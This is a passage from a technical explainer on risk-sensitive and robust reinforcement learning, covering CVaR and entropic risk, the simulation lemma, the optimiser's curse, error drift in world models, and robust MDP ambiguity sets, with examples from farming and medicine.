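The standard solution is to add a running total to the state. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) starts the total at a threshold and subtracts each reward as it arrives. This makes the Bellman equation work again, but the total can take any value, so the number of states grows enormously. The program also usually receives no useful signal until the end of the run. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) reformulated the problem so that a reward arrives at every step. They proved that their algorithms converge and bounded the error from rounding the running total.

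Another method adds the current risk level to the state instead. Chow and colleagues proposed it in 2015, and several research groups later adopted it. One application was motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau, Delage and colleagues proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the method can choose the wrong policy no matter how finely the computer divides the risk levels.

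Their counterexample has a single decision and a risk level of 50%. Half the time, the program starts in a state that gives a reward of 10. Otherwise, it chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. Across both starting states, the worst half of outcomes averages −14 if the program gambles and 0 if it doesn't, so 0 is the best possible value. The faulty method returns 4, which no policy achieves. Its calculation lets the policy adjust to each worst case after seeing it, whereas a real policy has to be fixed in advance. The method does evaluate a fixed policy correctly, which may be why the error went unnoticed for years. Tracking accumulated rewards avoids this flaw.

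### What the entropic measure makes easier, and what it costs

The entropic measure avoids these difficulties because exponentials turn sums into products. If the farm has already earned c and will earn X more, then exp(−β(c + X)) = exp(−βc) × exp(−βX). The first factor is the same for every action still available, so past earnings do not affect which action is best.

The entropic risk measure (ERM) has the tower property, and Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh note that no other risk measure that depends only on the distribution of returns has it. The mean and the worst case are ERM's two extremes, at β = 0 and β = ∞. According to *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), at least one policy that is best under ERM for the whole run also stays best from every later point. This is generally not true of other risk measures.

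Discounting can make the best plan bolder over time. In an example that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz take from a 1976 paper, a choice between two gambles recurs every second step, with a discount factor of ½. One gamble pays 0 or 4 with equal chance. The other pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, so its mean is lower but it is less risky. With β = 1, the less risky gamble is better at the first choice, where it is worth 1.10 against 0.68. By the second choice, discounting has shrunk all payoffs to a quarter, and the riskier gamble is worth more, 0.38 against 0.32. The best plan is therefore to take the less risky gamble once and the riskier one every time after that. A doctor might reasonably object to a treatment plan that becomes bolder merely because time has passed.

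Changing the units can reverse a preference in the same way. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh point out that a decision-maker who uses ERM may prefer one option when profits are in dollars and the other when they are in cents, unless they adjust β to match. β is also hard to discuss with the people affected, because a farmer can say how much the worst one season in twenty matters but not whether β should be 0.05 or 0.5.

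EVaR keeps most of ERM's computational advantage, and its level is easier to interpret. The best policy for EVaR is also the best policy for ERM at some β, so a computer can solve a series of ERM problems at different values of β and keep the best result. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh typically solved 20 to 50 in their tests. In four of their five test problems, the resulting policy had a better average in its worst 10% of runs than the policy that ignored risk.

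Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, remove the discount factor γ and assume that each run eventually ends. Both entropic measures then have a best policy that stays the same over time. They also warn against treating γ as the chance that the process continues, which is how Murphy interprets it. Discounting and random termination are interchangeable when the objective is an average, but they can lead to very different policies when the objective is risk-averse.

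In *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) study how to learn such a policy from data when ERM is applied afresh at each step. Their bounds on the amount of data needed grow exponentially with the degree of risk aversion and the length of the planning horizon. These guarantees therefore require the most data for long, high-stakes treatments, where caution matters most.

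### Is the protection worth the lost average?

The main objection to risk-averse policies is that average losses add up over many cases. Planting on day 102 instead of day 87 lowers the yield by 43 kg per hectare in a typical season, so a region with 100,000 hectares of maize loses about 4,300 tonnes. A hospital that treats thousands of patients could lose more lives or healthy years in total by protecting each patient against the worst outcome. CVaR is especially open to this criticism. At the 5% level, maximizing it means choosing a policy that adds a kilogram to the yield in the worst 5% of seasons, even if that policy removes 500 kg in every other season.

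Designers can make CVaR less extreme by combining it with the mean. They can also use a *spectral* risk measure, which gives gradually more weight to worse outcomes instead of imposing a cut-off. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) develops a way to learn policies using these measures, either through trial and error or from a fixed set of records. Both approaches reduce the loss in average benefit but don't eliminate it.

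A good average can hide disastrous outcomes partly because some losses cannot be recovered. For example, a farm that replants its own seed might see its stock grow by 50% in a good year and shrink by 40% in a bad one, with equal chance. Average growth is 5% a year, so after twenty years the average stock across many such farms is 2.7 times the original. But a good year followed by a bad one leaves a farm with 90% of what it had (1.5 × 0.6), so the median farm ends with about 35% of its original stock. A few very lucky farms pull up the average, which does not help a family living on the median farm.

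A good average can also hide who bears the losses. One field's surplus can cover another's failure if a single company owns both, but not if they belong to different families. Insurance or public aid can spread losses among families, and then the farming policy with the higher average may be better for everyone. But neighbouring fields share their weather and tend to fail in the same year, when an insurer has the least money to pay each claim. In medicine, nobody can transfer one patient's recovery to another.

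Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether an automated system acts on behalf of the individual whose case it is deciding or whoever is responsible for all its decisions together, and calls this the moral proxy problem. In *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), Thoma explains that the two perspectives can lead to different choices whenever there is risk, even if the decisions don't affect one another.

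The objection is strongest when outcomes are all-or-nothing. If a treatment can end only in survival or death, the policy with the highest average survival also causes the fewest deaths, just as the highest average in Go means the fewest losses, so a risk measure can't improve on it. A risk measure also helps little when doctors could have identified the vulnerable group beforehand. If the worst outcomes fall on patients who clear a drug slowly, a test for slow clearance would protect them without lowering the dose for everyone else.

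Protecting against the worst outcomes is easier to justify when harm comes in degrees, nobody can predict who will suffer it, and the person harmed cannot recover or receive compensation. The smallholder choosing a planting date meets all of those conditions, and giving up 1.2% of the average yield seems a small sacrifice for nearly doubling the harvest in the worst years. A company with a thousand scattered fields has much less reason to make it. Somebody still has to decide how much protection to apply, and *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes systems that copy their user's attitude to risk from systems whose attitude is fixed or limited by their developers. The first kind seems right for a planting adviser, because the farmer who chooses the level of protection also depends on the harvest for food.

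## How small errors in a model become large errors in a plan

A risk measure changes how a policy weighs good and bad outcomes, but their probabilities still come from an estimated model. Planning can magnify that model's errors. They accumulate over the steps of a run, and the search for the best policy favours actions whose value the model overestimates. The resulting policy may also lead into situations for which there are hardly any data.

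### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* bounds how much errors in the transition probabilities can distort the value of a fixed policy. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in a 2002 paper on exploration. The version below follows *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024).

Suppose the same policy is evaluated under two models of a problem. Under the true model, the policy leads from state s to state s′ with probability P(s, s′). Under the *nominal model*, which is the best estimate from the data, that probability is P̂(s, s′). Rewards are the same in both models and lie between 0 and 1, so with discount factor γ, a state's value is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

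Let ε be the largest total, over all states, of the absolute differences between the nominal model's probabilities and the real ones. If spraying works with probability 0.80 in the nominal model and 0.79 in reality, the chances of success and failure are each off by 0.01, so the total is 0.02.

Because the policy is fixed, the Bellman equation needs no maximum:

V(s) = R(s) + γ × Σ P(s, s′) × V(s′)

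V̂(s) = R(s) + γ × Σ P̂(s, s′) × V̂(s′)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives two sums:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ × Σ [P(s, s′) − P̂(s, s′)] × V(s′) + γ × Σ P̂(s, s′) × [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first sum is the damage from one wrong prediction. The nominal model puts at most ε/2 of the probability on the wrong next states, and the best and worst states differ in value by at most 1/(1 − γ), so the first sum is at most γε / (2(1 − γ)).

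The second sum is a discounted average of the errors at the next states. If D is the largest error at any state, this part is no larger than γD. Together:

D ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)) + γD

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma:

D ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because each wrong prediction can affect the whole remaining future, and a new one can occur at every step. With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99 it is 99 out of a possible 100, so for the same error of one percentage point, the bound allows almost any mistake about the policy's value. Errors in the rewards matter less, since an additional error of 0.02 there would add at most 0.2 in the first case and 2 in the second.

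### The largest possible error and the likely one

The lemma gives only an upper bound on the error, so the actual error can be smaller. Lobel and Parr show that when the horizon is long, the bound is loose even for the worst case. The lemma's proof allows the nominal model to misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two models still share after t steps, which is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ. Their bound on the error is 0.83 out of 10 for γ = 0.9 and 49.7 out of 100 for γ = 0.99. They also construct a problem whose error equals their bound, so no smaller bound holds for every problem.

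Their construction amounts to adding a small chance of entering a state with no way out. For example, suppose a pump earns 1 at every step while it runs. In the nominal model it runs forever, but the real pump has a 1% chance at each step of breaking for good. With γ = 0.99, the model predicts a value of 100, while the true value is about 50. If a broken pump instead had a 50% chance of repair at each step, the true value would be about 98. The model omits the same 1% chance of breakdown in both cases, but its value estimate is much further off when the damage is permanent.

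Random sampling error usually does less harm than the lemma allows. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that a program can estimate a policy's value accurately from far fewer observations than it would need to learn the transition probabilities. For a given horizon and accuracy, the number of observations needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, while the number of probabilities grows with the square of the number of states. Errors in individual probabilities largely cancel when the program averages over next states. But this result assumes that the program can sample every state equally often, which is impossible on a farm or in a hospital. Systematic errors, such as those from the exponential curve that Lobo and colleagues fitted to pests with logistic growth, also do not cancel.

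### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The lemma applies to a policy chosen in advance. A planning program instead picks whichever policy looks best in the nominal model. Lobel and Parr note that this policy can fall short of the truly best one by up to twice the bound, since the model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the chosen one.

Suppose ten pesticides are equally good and each would earn a farmer $1,000. Field trials estimate the profit from each with a normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $500. The highest of ten such estimates is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high, so the best-looking pesticide appears to earn about $1,770, but a farmer who buys it earns only $1,000.

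*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value falls short of its estimate on average, even when every individual estimate is unbiased. The shortfall shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. According to corrected figures that Smith and Winkler published in 2007, the average shortfall with three equally good options is 0.85 standard deviations. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they are three apart.

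In a sequential problem, the program picks the highest estimated value in every state, and each inflated estimate enters the calculation for earlier states. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, measured the effect using records of 1.72 million customers of a mail-order clothing company. Their model sorted customers into 64 states by how recently, how often and at what prices they had bought. The only decision was whether to send each customer the next catalogue.

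For the company's existing policy, estimates from small samples averaged $28.65, against $28.54 from the full data, so there was almost no bias. But when the researchers used 1% of the data to compute the best policy, the model's prediction for that policy was too high by about $2.10, or 6.3% of the best achievable value. With 20% of the data, the excess was about 1.6%.

Mannor and colleagues recommend choosing the policy with one part of the data and evaluating it with the rest. This corrects the prediction but does not improve the policy. It also works only if the errors in the two parts are independent. If the modeller has assumed the wrong growth curve for a pest, both parts produce the same mistake and the check does not detect it.

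Predictions can also be too optimistic for reasons other than selection. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner's predicted return exceeded its actual return, by 2.05 to 2.19 for plans of 10 steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 for plans of 30 steps. The errors were nearly the same size even though the planners searched in different ways. The likely cause was a shared estimate of later rewards, which the training method had deliberately biased upward.

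### Where the new policy goes and the data do not

The estimates for the ten pesticides were equally reliable, but real data come from an older policy, and estimates are worst for the actions it seldom took. If nine of the pesticides have an error of $100 and the tenth, which farmers have barely tried, has an error of $1,000, the tenth will have the highest estimate about 44% of the time. When it does, that estimate will be about $900 too high. *SAFER* (2026), which applies the optimiser's curse to a planner for self-driving cars, notes that maximisation draws the planner towards manoeuvres its training data typically do not cover.

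Each unfamiliar action can then lead to an unfamiliar state, where the model is even less reliable. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the simulation lemma, with a separate term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio of a model's squared error along a good policy's path to its squared error on the recorded data. The paper's bound on lost performance grows with the square root of the largest such ratio, so a ratio of 100 makes the bound ten times as large as a ratio of 1 would. If the records omit something a good policy would do, such as a treatment that doctors never gave to the sickest patients, the ratio can be infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

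Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, measured this drift in a computer game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers. Kieto trained a neural network on recorded matches to imitate the game, then trained a policy entirely inside this learned simulator, which researchers call a *world model*.

The world model predicted the right number of tower falls in matches like those in its training data, but 1.79 times the actual number in matches played by the policy. After 200 time steps, its predictions of the heroes' and towers' health were less accurate than assuming that nothing had changed.

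More training inside this world model ruined the policy. Its wins in the real game rose to about 30 out of 60, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. Kieto tracked reward and other quantities inside the model, but none of them reflected the collapse. Real matches showed that the heroes were giving up fighting because the model rewarded safe play too much.

Kieto then kept retraining the world model on the policy's newest real matches, which brought predicted tower falls to within 16% of the true number. With the policy's training method unchanged, the better model added 9.2 percentage points to the real win rate. Retraining, a change to the reward, and a rule that kept the policy close to its best version so far together raised the win rate from 33.7% to 70.2% on one side of the map. That side has a large advantage, and the policy never won from the other. The whole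 process took about 46,000 real matches, most of them to decide which version of the policy to keep.

Drift can also hide the difference between a good policy and a poor one. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared robot policies' success rates inside several world models with those in a conventional simulator. Two of the world models overestimated success, especially for the weaker policies. A model trained mainly on successful demonstrations has few examples of failure, so a developer who used it to choose between policies would underestimate the gap between them.

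### Predictions built on earlier predictions

To look many steps ahead, a world model uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) sets out the standard argument for how the error can grow:

error after the next step ≤ L × present error + e

Here e is the largest error in a single prediction, and L is the most by which the model can magnify a difference between two starting points. Suppose that a model of a moving robot is wrong by at most 1 cm per step:

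| Magnification L | Largest error after 10 steps | Largest error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 cm | 5 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 11.6 m |

When L is below 1, old errors fade and the total error levels off, but when L is above 1, errors can grow exponentially. Errors in predicting a pest population can do both. Early in an outbreak, an error in the estimated number of insects multiplies along with the insects, but as the population nears the limit of what the field can feed, high and low estimates converge on the same number.

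*Rollback* (2026) measured how a world model's prediction errors grew during a real robot's attempts to extract blocks. The researchers gave the model the recorded actions from 64 attempts and compared its predicted images with the camera's. The average error per image rose 1.90-fold from the first quarter of the run to the last. After the model was trained further on the policy's own data, the error rose only 1.38-fold, though that data included the attempts used for the test.

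Some of this error growth comes from the network itself rather than the environment it models. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), prediction errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests when the network lacked layer normalisation, a common technique that keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range. Adding layer normalisation consistently prevented this.

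A low average error can still be dangerous, because a few errors may cause all the harm. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, tested a policy that had scored a perfect 21 at Pong in a world model. In a version of the game whose screen occasionally went black, it scored 15. The run had about 1,860 steps and 15 blackouts, but only two blackouts caused the lower score. The first came at step 536 and led to a lost point at step 600. The researchers identified these two by replacing real steps with the world model's version and checking whether the score recovered.

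### When the errors stay small

Short plans leave less time for errors to build up. Lobel and Parr give the standard bound for an undiscounted run of H steps as εH(H − 1)/4. With ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.45 out of a possible 10 for ten steps and 49.5 out of a possible 100 for a hundred steps. But a short plan ignores delayed effects, such as the harvest that a pesticide saves.

Frequent feedback helps too, because each new observation replaces a predicted state with a measured one. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that looks a short way ahead, takes one action, observes the result and plans again. On the task of swinging up a simulated two-part pendulum, the planner's predicted and actual returns differed little, which the paper attributes to the short horizon and constant replanning.

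Robots can often replan this way, and the driving planner in *SAFER* does so ten times a second. Medicine and farming offer fewer chances to correct a plan. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that long-range predictions of a patient's condition can become unreliable as errors compound. A doctor may wait hours for the test result that would correct them. A farmer can count the insects in the traps every week but sees the harvest only once a year.

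Feedback corrects the program's estimate of the current state, but not its model of what actions do. In the earlier example of resistant pests, the program would keep recommending the same pesticide even if the traps were full every week, unless it also revised its estimate of how often spraying works.

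## Choosing a policy that holds up under many plausible models

A farmer who does not know whether the local pests are resistant could work out one policy for resistant pests and another for susceptible ones, but can follow only one this season. In a *robust Markov decision process*, the designer judges each policy by its expected return under the least favourable model in the ambiguity set. The standard theory comes from *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002; journal version 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005).

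### The robust Bellman equation

Iyengar gives every pair of state and action its own set of plausible probabilities for the next state, written 𝒫(s, a). The Bellman equation then gains one extra step:

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ × min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × V(s′) }

For each action, the computer finds the probabilities in the set that give the lowest average value over the next states. It adds this value to the action's immediate reward, then picks the action with the highest total.

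A common choice is the L1 set, which contains every distribution over next states whose absolute differences from the nominal probabilities add up to at most ε. Any probability that one state gains has to come from another, so at most ε/2 can move. To find the worst case, the computer ranks the next states by value, takes ε/2 from the best one and adds it to the worst. If the best state has a probability below ε/2, the rest comes from the second best. A disastrous state can therefore affect the result even if the nominal model assigns it zero probability.

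The method of repeated guesses still converges to the only solution, even with the extra step. Iyengar also proved that a policy needs neither memory nor randomness to achieve the best worst-case result over these sets. Designers can also require a safety limit, such as a maximum dose, to hold in the worst case.

### Two treatments and 26,600 patients

In an invented example, treatment A brings a benefit of 100 with estimated probability 0.9 and a harm of 500 otherwise, so its mean is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Treatment B gives a benefit of 35 for certain. The standard objective selects A because its mean is higher.

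Now suppose the total absolute error in A's probabilities could reach 0.04. In the worst case, a probability of 0.02 moves from benefit to harm, and A's mean drops to 0.88 × 100 − 0.12 × 500 = 28. B is still worth 35, so B is the robust choice.

A's worst-case mean is 40 − 300ε, which equals 35 when ε is 1/60, or about 0.017. A therefore has the better worst-case mean only if doctors know its failure rate to within about 0.8 percentage points.

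A standard bound shows how much data that takes. If n independent patients have received a treatment with k possible outcomes, then with probability at least 1 − δ the observed frequencies have a total absolute error of at most

√[ (2/n) × log((2ᵏ − 2)/δ) ]

With two outcomes and 95% confidence, the logarithm is 3.69. Setting the bound equal to 1/60 gives n = 2 × 3.69 × 60², or about 26,600 patients. A trial of about 4,600 patients would give an error of 0.04, so the robust choice would still be B.

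The worst mean across the plausible models is still an average over patients. With enough data, the robust objective therefore selects A again, even though A harms one patient in ten. A doctor who finds that harm unacceptable needs an objective that includes a risk measure.

### Building the set from records

The L1 bound has to hold for any failure rate, which makes it loose when failures are rare. Iyengar prefers sets based on relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

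D(p‖p̂) = Σ p(s′) × log( p(s′) / p̂(s′) )

Here p̂ stands for the observed frequencies. In large samples, 2n times the divergence of the true probabilities from p̂ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, so the designer can look up the radius for any desired confidence level. For treatment A at 95%, the radius is 3.84/(2n).

A Bayesian designer starts instead with a prior, a judgement of how likely each failure rate is before seeing any data, and updates it with the records. The ambiguity set then contains the models that remain most credible. The method changes the number of patients considerably, assuming that A harmed 10% of them:

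| How the designer builds the set | Patients needed before A wins |
|---|---|
| L1 set, standard bound | about 26,600 |
| Relative entropy, large-sample approximation | about 5,100 |
| Bayesian, all failure rates equally likely at first, upper limit only | about 3,800 |

The smaller numbers depend on more assumptions. The Bayesian method also reduces the data needed by guarding only against failure rates that are too high, since lower rates would do no harm.

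Reazul Russel and Marek Petrik extended this idea to sequential problems. A set of models can guarantee a minimum return if it contains one at least as unfavourable as the true model, even if it leaves out the true model itself. For treatment A, a set containing only the 12% failure rate gives the same worst mean of 28 as the whole range from 8% to 12%. Russel and Petrik also weighted errors differently for different next states. Moving probability between two states of nearly equal value hardly changes the return, so the designer can allow larger errors there and set stricter limits elsewhere. Rough estimates of the values are enough to choose good weights, and in their tests the resulting guarantees were significantly tighter.

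Such savings are especially important in larger problems. The toy farm has 51 pest levels and five actions, so the L1 bound has to hold for all 255 state-action pairs at once. The bound then rules out nothing for a pair with fewer than 22 observations. Lobo and colleagues had 300 transitions, little more than one per pair, so the L1 set would contain every possible model, and the robust policy would prepare for the worst possible pest outcome at every step.

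Relative-entropy sets can also be dangerous, because they exclude outcomes that haven't been observed. If none of the first 50 patients on a new drug had a fatal reaction, the observed frequency is zero. Any model that allows such a reaction then has infinite divergence from the data, so the set excludes it. An L1 set would allow for a fatal reaction, as would a suitable prior.

None of these methods protects against a model with the wrong mathematical form. If a pest population grows logistically, an ambiguity set containing only exponential curves excludes the true curve, however wide the designer makes the set.

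### What rectangularity exaggerates

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate worst case for each state-action pair. This is valid only if the ambiguity set is *rectangular*, meaning that the true probabilities for one pair do not restrict those for another. A plot of one pair's plausible values against another's is then a filled rectangle, because every combination is possible.

Without this kind of structure, the computer cannot solve the problem one state at a time. The worst probabilities in one state may rule out the worst ones in another, so it may have to compare combinations of probabilities across all states. With 51 states and just two possibilities in each, there are more than two quadrillion combinations. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve all large cases in a reasonable time. Even finding the worst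 case for a single fixed policy is NP-hard.

Rectangularity makes the problem tractable by allowing combinations that cannot occur. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball and reveals first whether it is green and later whether it is red or blue. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the mix, but a rectangular set can use a different mix at each stage. For a person betting on red, the worst mix at the first stage is 60 green balls, which leaves a 1/3 chance that the ball is not green. At the second stage the worst mix is 60 blue balls, so a ball that is not green has a 1/3 chance of being red. Multiplying the two gives red a chance of 1/9, which no single mix can produce.

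A rectangular uncertainty set can overstate the total error when the individual errors are independent. Suppose a course of treatment has ten decisions, and the records leave a margin of error of 10 points on each. A rectangular set allows all ten errors to reach their worst values together, for a total of 100 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the margin for the total is only √10 × 10, or about 32 points.

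A rectangular set also lets the probabilities change every time the program returns to the same state. Iyengar showed that this doesn't change the worst case for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, but it does matter for a policy that learns as it goes. If a drug's failure rate is fixed, a doctor can try treatment A on some patients and switch to B if too many are harmed, but the rectangular calculation leaves out the benefit of learning from those first patients.

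Wiesemann and colleagues loosened the condition to *s-rectangularity*, which keeps the states separate but can link the actions within a state. The best policy may then be random. Suppose two treatments like A share a total error of 0.04. If a doctor always uses the same one, the worst mean is 28, because all of the error can fall on it. Tossing a coin for each patient raises the worst mean to 34, though some patients might object to having their treatment chosen at random.

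Goyal and Grand-Clément (2022), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity*, link the states as well, through a few shared factors that determine the transition probabilities in every state. Resistance to a pesticide could be one such factor, since it would weaken the chemical at every level of infestation. But Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, found that only s-rectangular sets are tractable in full generality, while other structures need further conditions. Designers who want realistic links between states must therefore accept restrictions elsewhere or use approximate answers.

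### Between the average and the worst case

A worst case takes no account of how plausible a model is, as long as it belongs to the set. *Soft-robust* objectives do. The designer assigns a probability to each plausible model, calculates a policy's expected return under each, and applies a risk measure to the results:

maximise over π: Risk over P of { E(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … given P) }

If the risk measure is the average, a model with a low return counts only in proportion to its probability. Roboticists use the average when they train a policy on randomly varied simulators. If the measure is the minimum, the objective is again the robust one.

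Suppose treatment A's failure rate is 8%, 10% or 12%, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Its mean is then 52, 40 or 28, compared with 35 for B. A is better if we use the average over the three models, which is 40, but B is better if we use the minimum, which is 28. With CVaR, the choice depends on what share of the models, counted from the worst, we average over. The worst half averages 34, so B is better. The worst 60% averages exactly 35, which is a tie, and with any larger share A is better. Petrik points out that the probabilities of the models are often unknown, in which case somebody has to supply them by judgement.

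CVaR is also a worst case in its own right. Suppose the probabilities of the outcomes may change, but none may rise to more than 1/α times its original value. Then

CVaR_α(X) = minimum over q of E_q[X], where q(x) ≤ p(x)/α for every outcome x

Here p is the original distribution and q is the altered one. At the 5% level, each probability can grow by a factor of up to 20. For the bold farm policy, the chance of a disastrous season rises from 2% to 40%, and the other 60% goes to poor seasons. The average is 0.4 × (−90,000) + 0.6 × 5,000 = −$33,000, which equals the CVaR calculated earlier.

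The two formulas always agree. Take any threshold z. A return is never lower than z minus its shortfall below z, so

E_q[X] ≥ z − E_q[max(z − X, 0)] ≥ z − (1/α) × E[max(z − X, 0)]

The second step holds because q never exceeds p/α. The right-hand side is the expression that defines CVaR, so no permitted q can make the average lower than CVaR. Giving the worst outcomes as much probability as the cap allows makes the average equal to CVaR, which is the average of the worst fraction α of runs.

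EVaR has a similar interpretation. Its formula has the same form as Iyengar's solution for relative-entropy sets, with a radius of log(1/α). At the 5% level this radius is about 3.0, whereas the set for treatment A after 5,100 patients has a radius of about 0.0004. A risk measure at a commonly used level protects against much larger distortions than sampling error in a big trial would justify, because it is meant to guard against bad luck.

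In a problem with many steps, CVaR of the return caps the probabilities of whole runs. Applying the same cap to each transition instead gives nested CVaR, which is a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set. Nested CVaR is too pessimistic for the same reason that the impossible urn arises.

### The price in average return

Iyengar tested robust policies on randomly generated stopping problems. In one of them, a program moved among 100 states and chose up to ten times between stopping for a reward and accepting a penalty to continue. Iyengar estimated the transition probabilities from a simulated path of a million steps. With a 95% confidence set, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the standard one if the nominal model was right, but more than two and a half times as much in the worst case. Iyengar attributed this to the two policies differing in only a few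 critical states.

The comparison favours the robust policy because the worst case was defined by the same set used to compute that policy. It also doesn't measure how often anything like the worst case happens. If the nominal model is usually about right, the robust policy will regularly lose the 15% and only rarely benefit from its protection.

Another objection is that the robust objective does not count what a cautious choice gives up. If treatment A's failure rate is 12%, a doctor who chose A loses 7 points per patient compared with B, but if it is 8%, a doctor who chose B loses 17 points compared with A. These losses are called regret. A designer who wants to keep the largest regret small would choose A, even though the worst-case objective selects B from the same data. Regret is a reasonable criterion if losses from overconfidence and from caution are equally bad. It is less suitable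 when overconfidence leads to a death and caution to a slower recovery, unless the scores already reflect that difference.

### Computing time

Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) wrote in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that relative-entropy sets add robustness with practically no extra computation. In Iyengar's tests, which used a related kind of set, the robust calculation took nearly twice as long as the ordinary one with 500 states and almost five times as long with 2,000.

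Robust updates with other sets were much slower at first. In Petrik's benchmark, a stock-management problem with 200 states and actions, an ordinary Bellman update took 0.04 seconds. A general-purpose solver took 1.1 minutes for the robust update with a separate L1 set for every state and action, and 16.7 minutes with an s-rectangular L1 set. Specialised algorithms cut these times to 0.6 and 0.7 seconds. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) developed such methods for weighted L1 sets, and *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) provides a common framework for a broad class of s-rectangular sets.

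Two results from 2026 settle much of the remaining theory for problems with a finite number of states. Both apply to sets that can be described by linear constraints, such as L1 sets, and that treat each state and action separately. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) shows that for a fixed discount factor, computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) then writes the entire problem as a single linear program, a standard form that existing software solves well. Earlier attempts had produced only approximations or much harder problems. The construction does not extend to all s-rectangular sets, because the best policy there can involve irrational probabilities even when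 every number in the problem is a fraction.

### The curious price in data

Robustness can also change how much data a program needs. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary and robust learning when a simulator of the nominal model can supply any transition on request. It measures the size of the ambiguity set either by *total variation*, σ, which is half the total absolute error, or by the *χ² divergence*, which sums the squared errors after dividing each by its nominal probability.

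Let N be the number of pairs of state and action, and η the acceptable error in the policy's value. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples required is:

- ordinary learning: N / ((1 − γ)³ × η²)
- robust learning, total variation: N / ((1 − γ)² × max(1 − γ, σ) × η²)

With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the robust problem needs a tenth as many samples as the ordinary one. For a χ² set with a radius of 0.1, Chen and colleagues' updated bounds imply that it needs at least ten times as many as the ordinary one.

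Total variation makes learning easier because a share σ of the probability can move to the worst state at every step. Good and bad states then differ less in their robust value, so small errors in the probabilities matter less. But this also weakens the goal, because a designer who sets σ at 0.1 is planning for a world that goes badly wrong about once in ten steps, and the distant future hardly affects such a plan.

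With χ² sets, a tiny error in the estimated probability of a rare event can cause a large error in the worst case. Suppose a fatal reaction has a true probability of 1 in 10,000 and the radius of the set is 1. The worst case raises that probability by √0.0001, to about 1%. But if the data contain no such reaction, the worst case leaves it at zero. The program therefore needs enough samples to include very rare events. Relative-entropy sets have the same weakness.

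The number of extra samples robustness requires depends on the goal as well as the set. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) uses total-variation sets and studies policies that maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited future. Robustness required extra samples only when the acceptable error was small compared with σ times the long-run advantage of starting in the best state instead of the worst.

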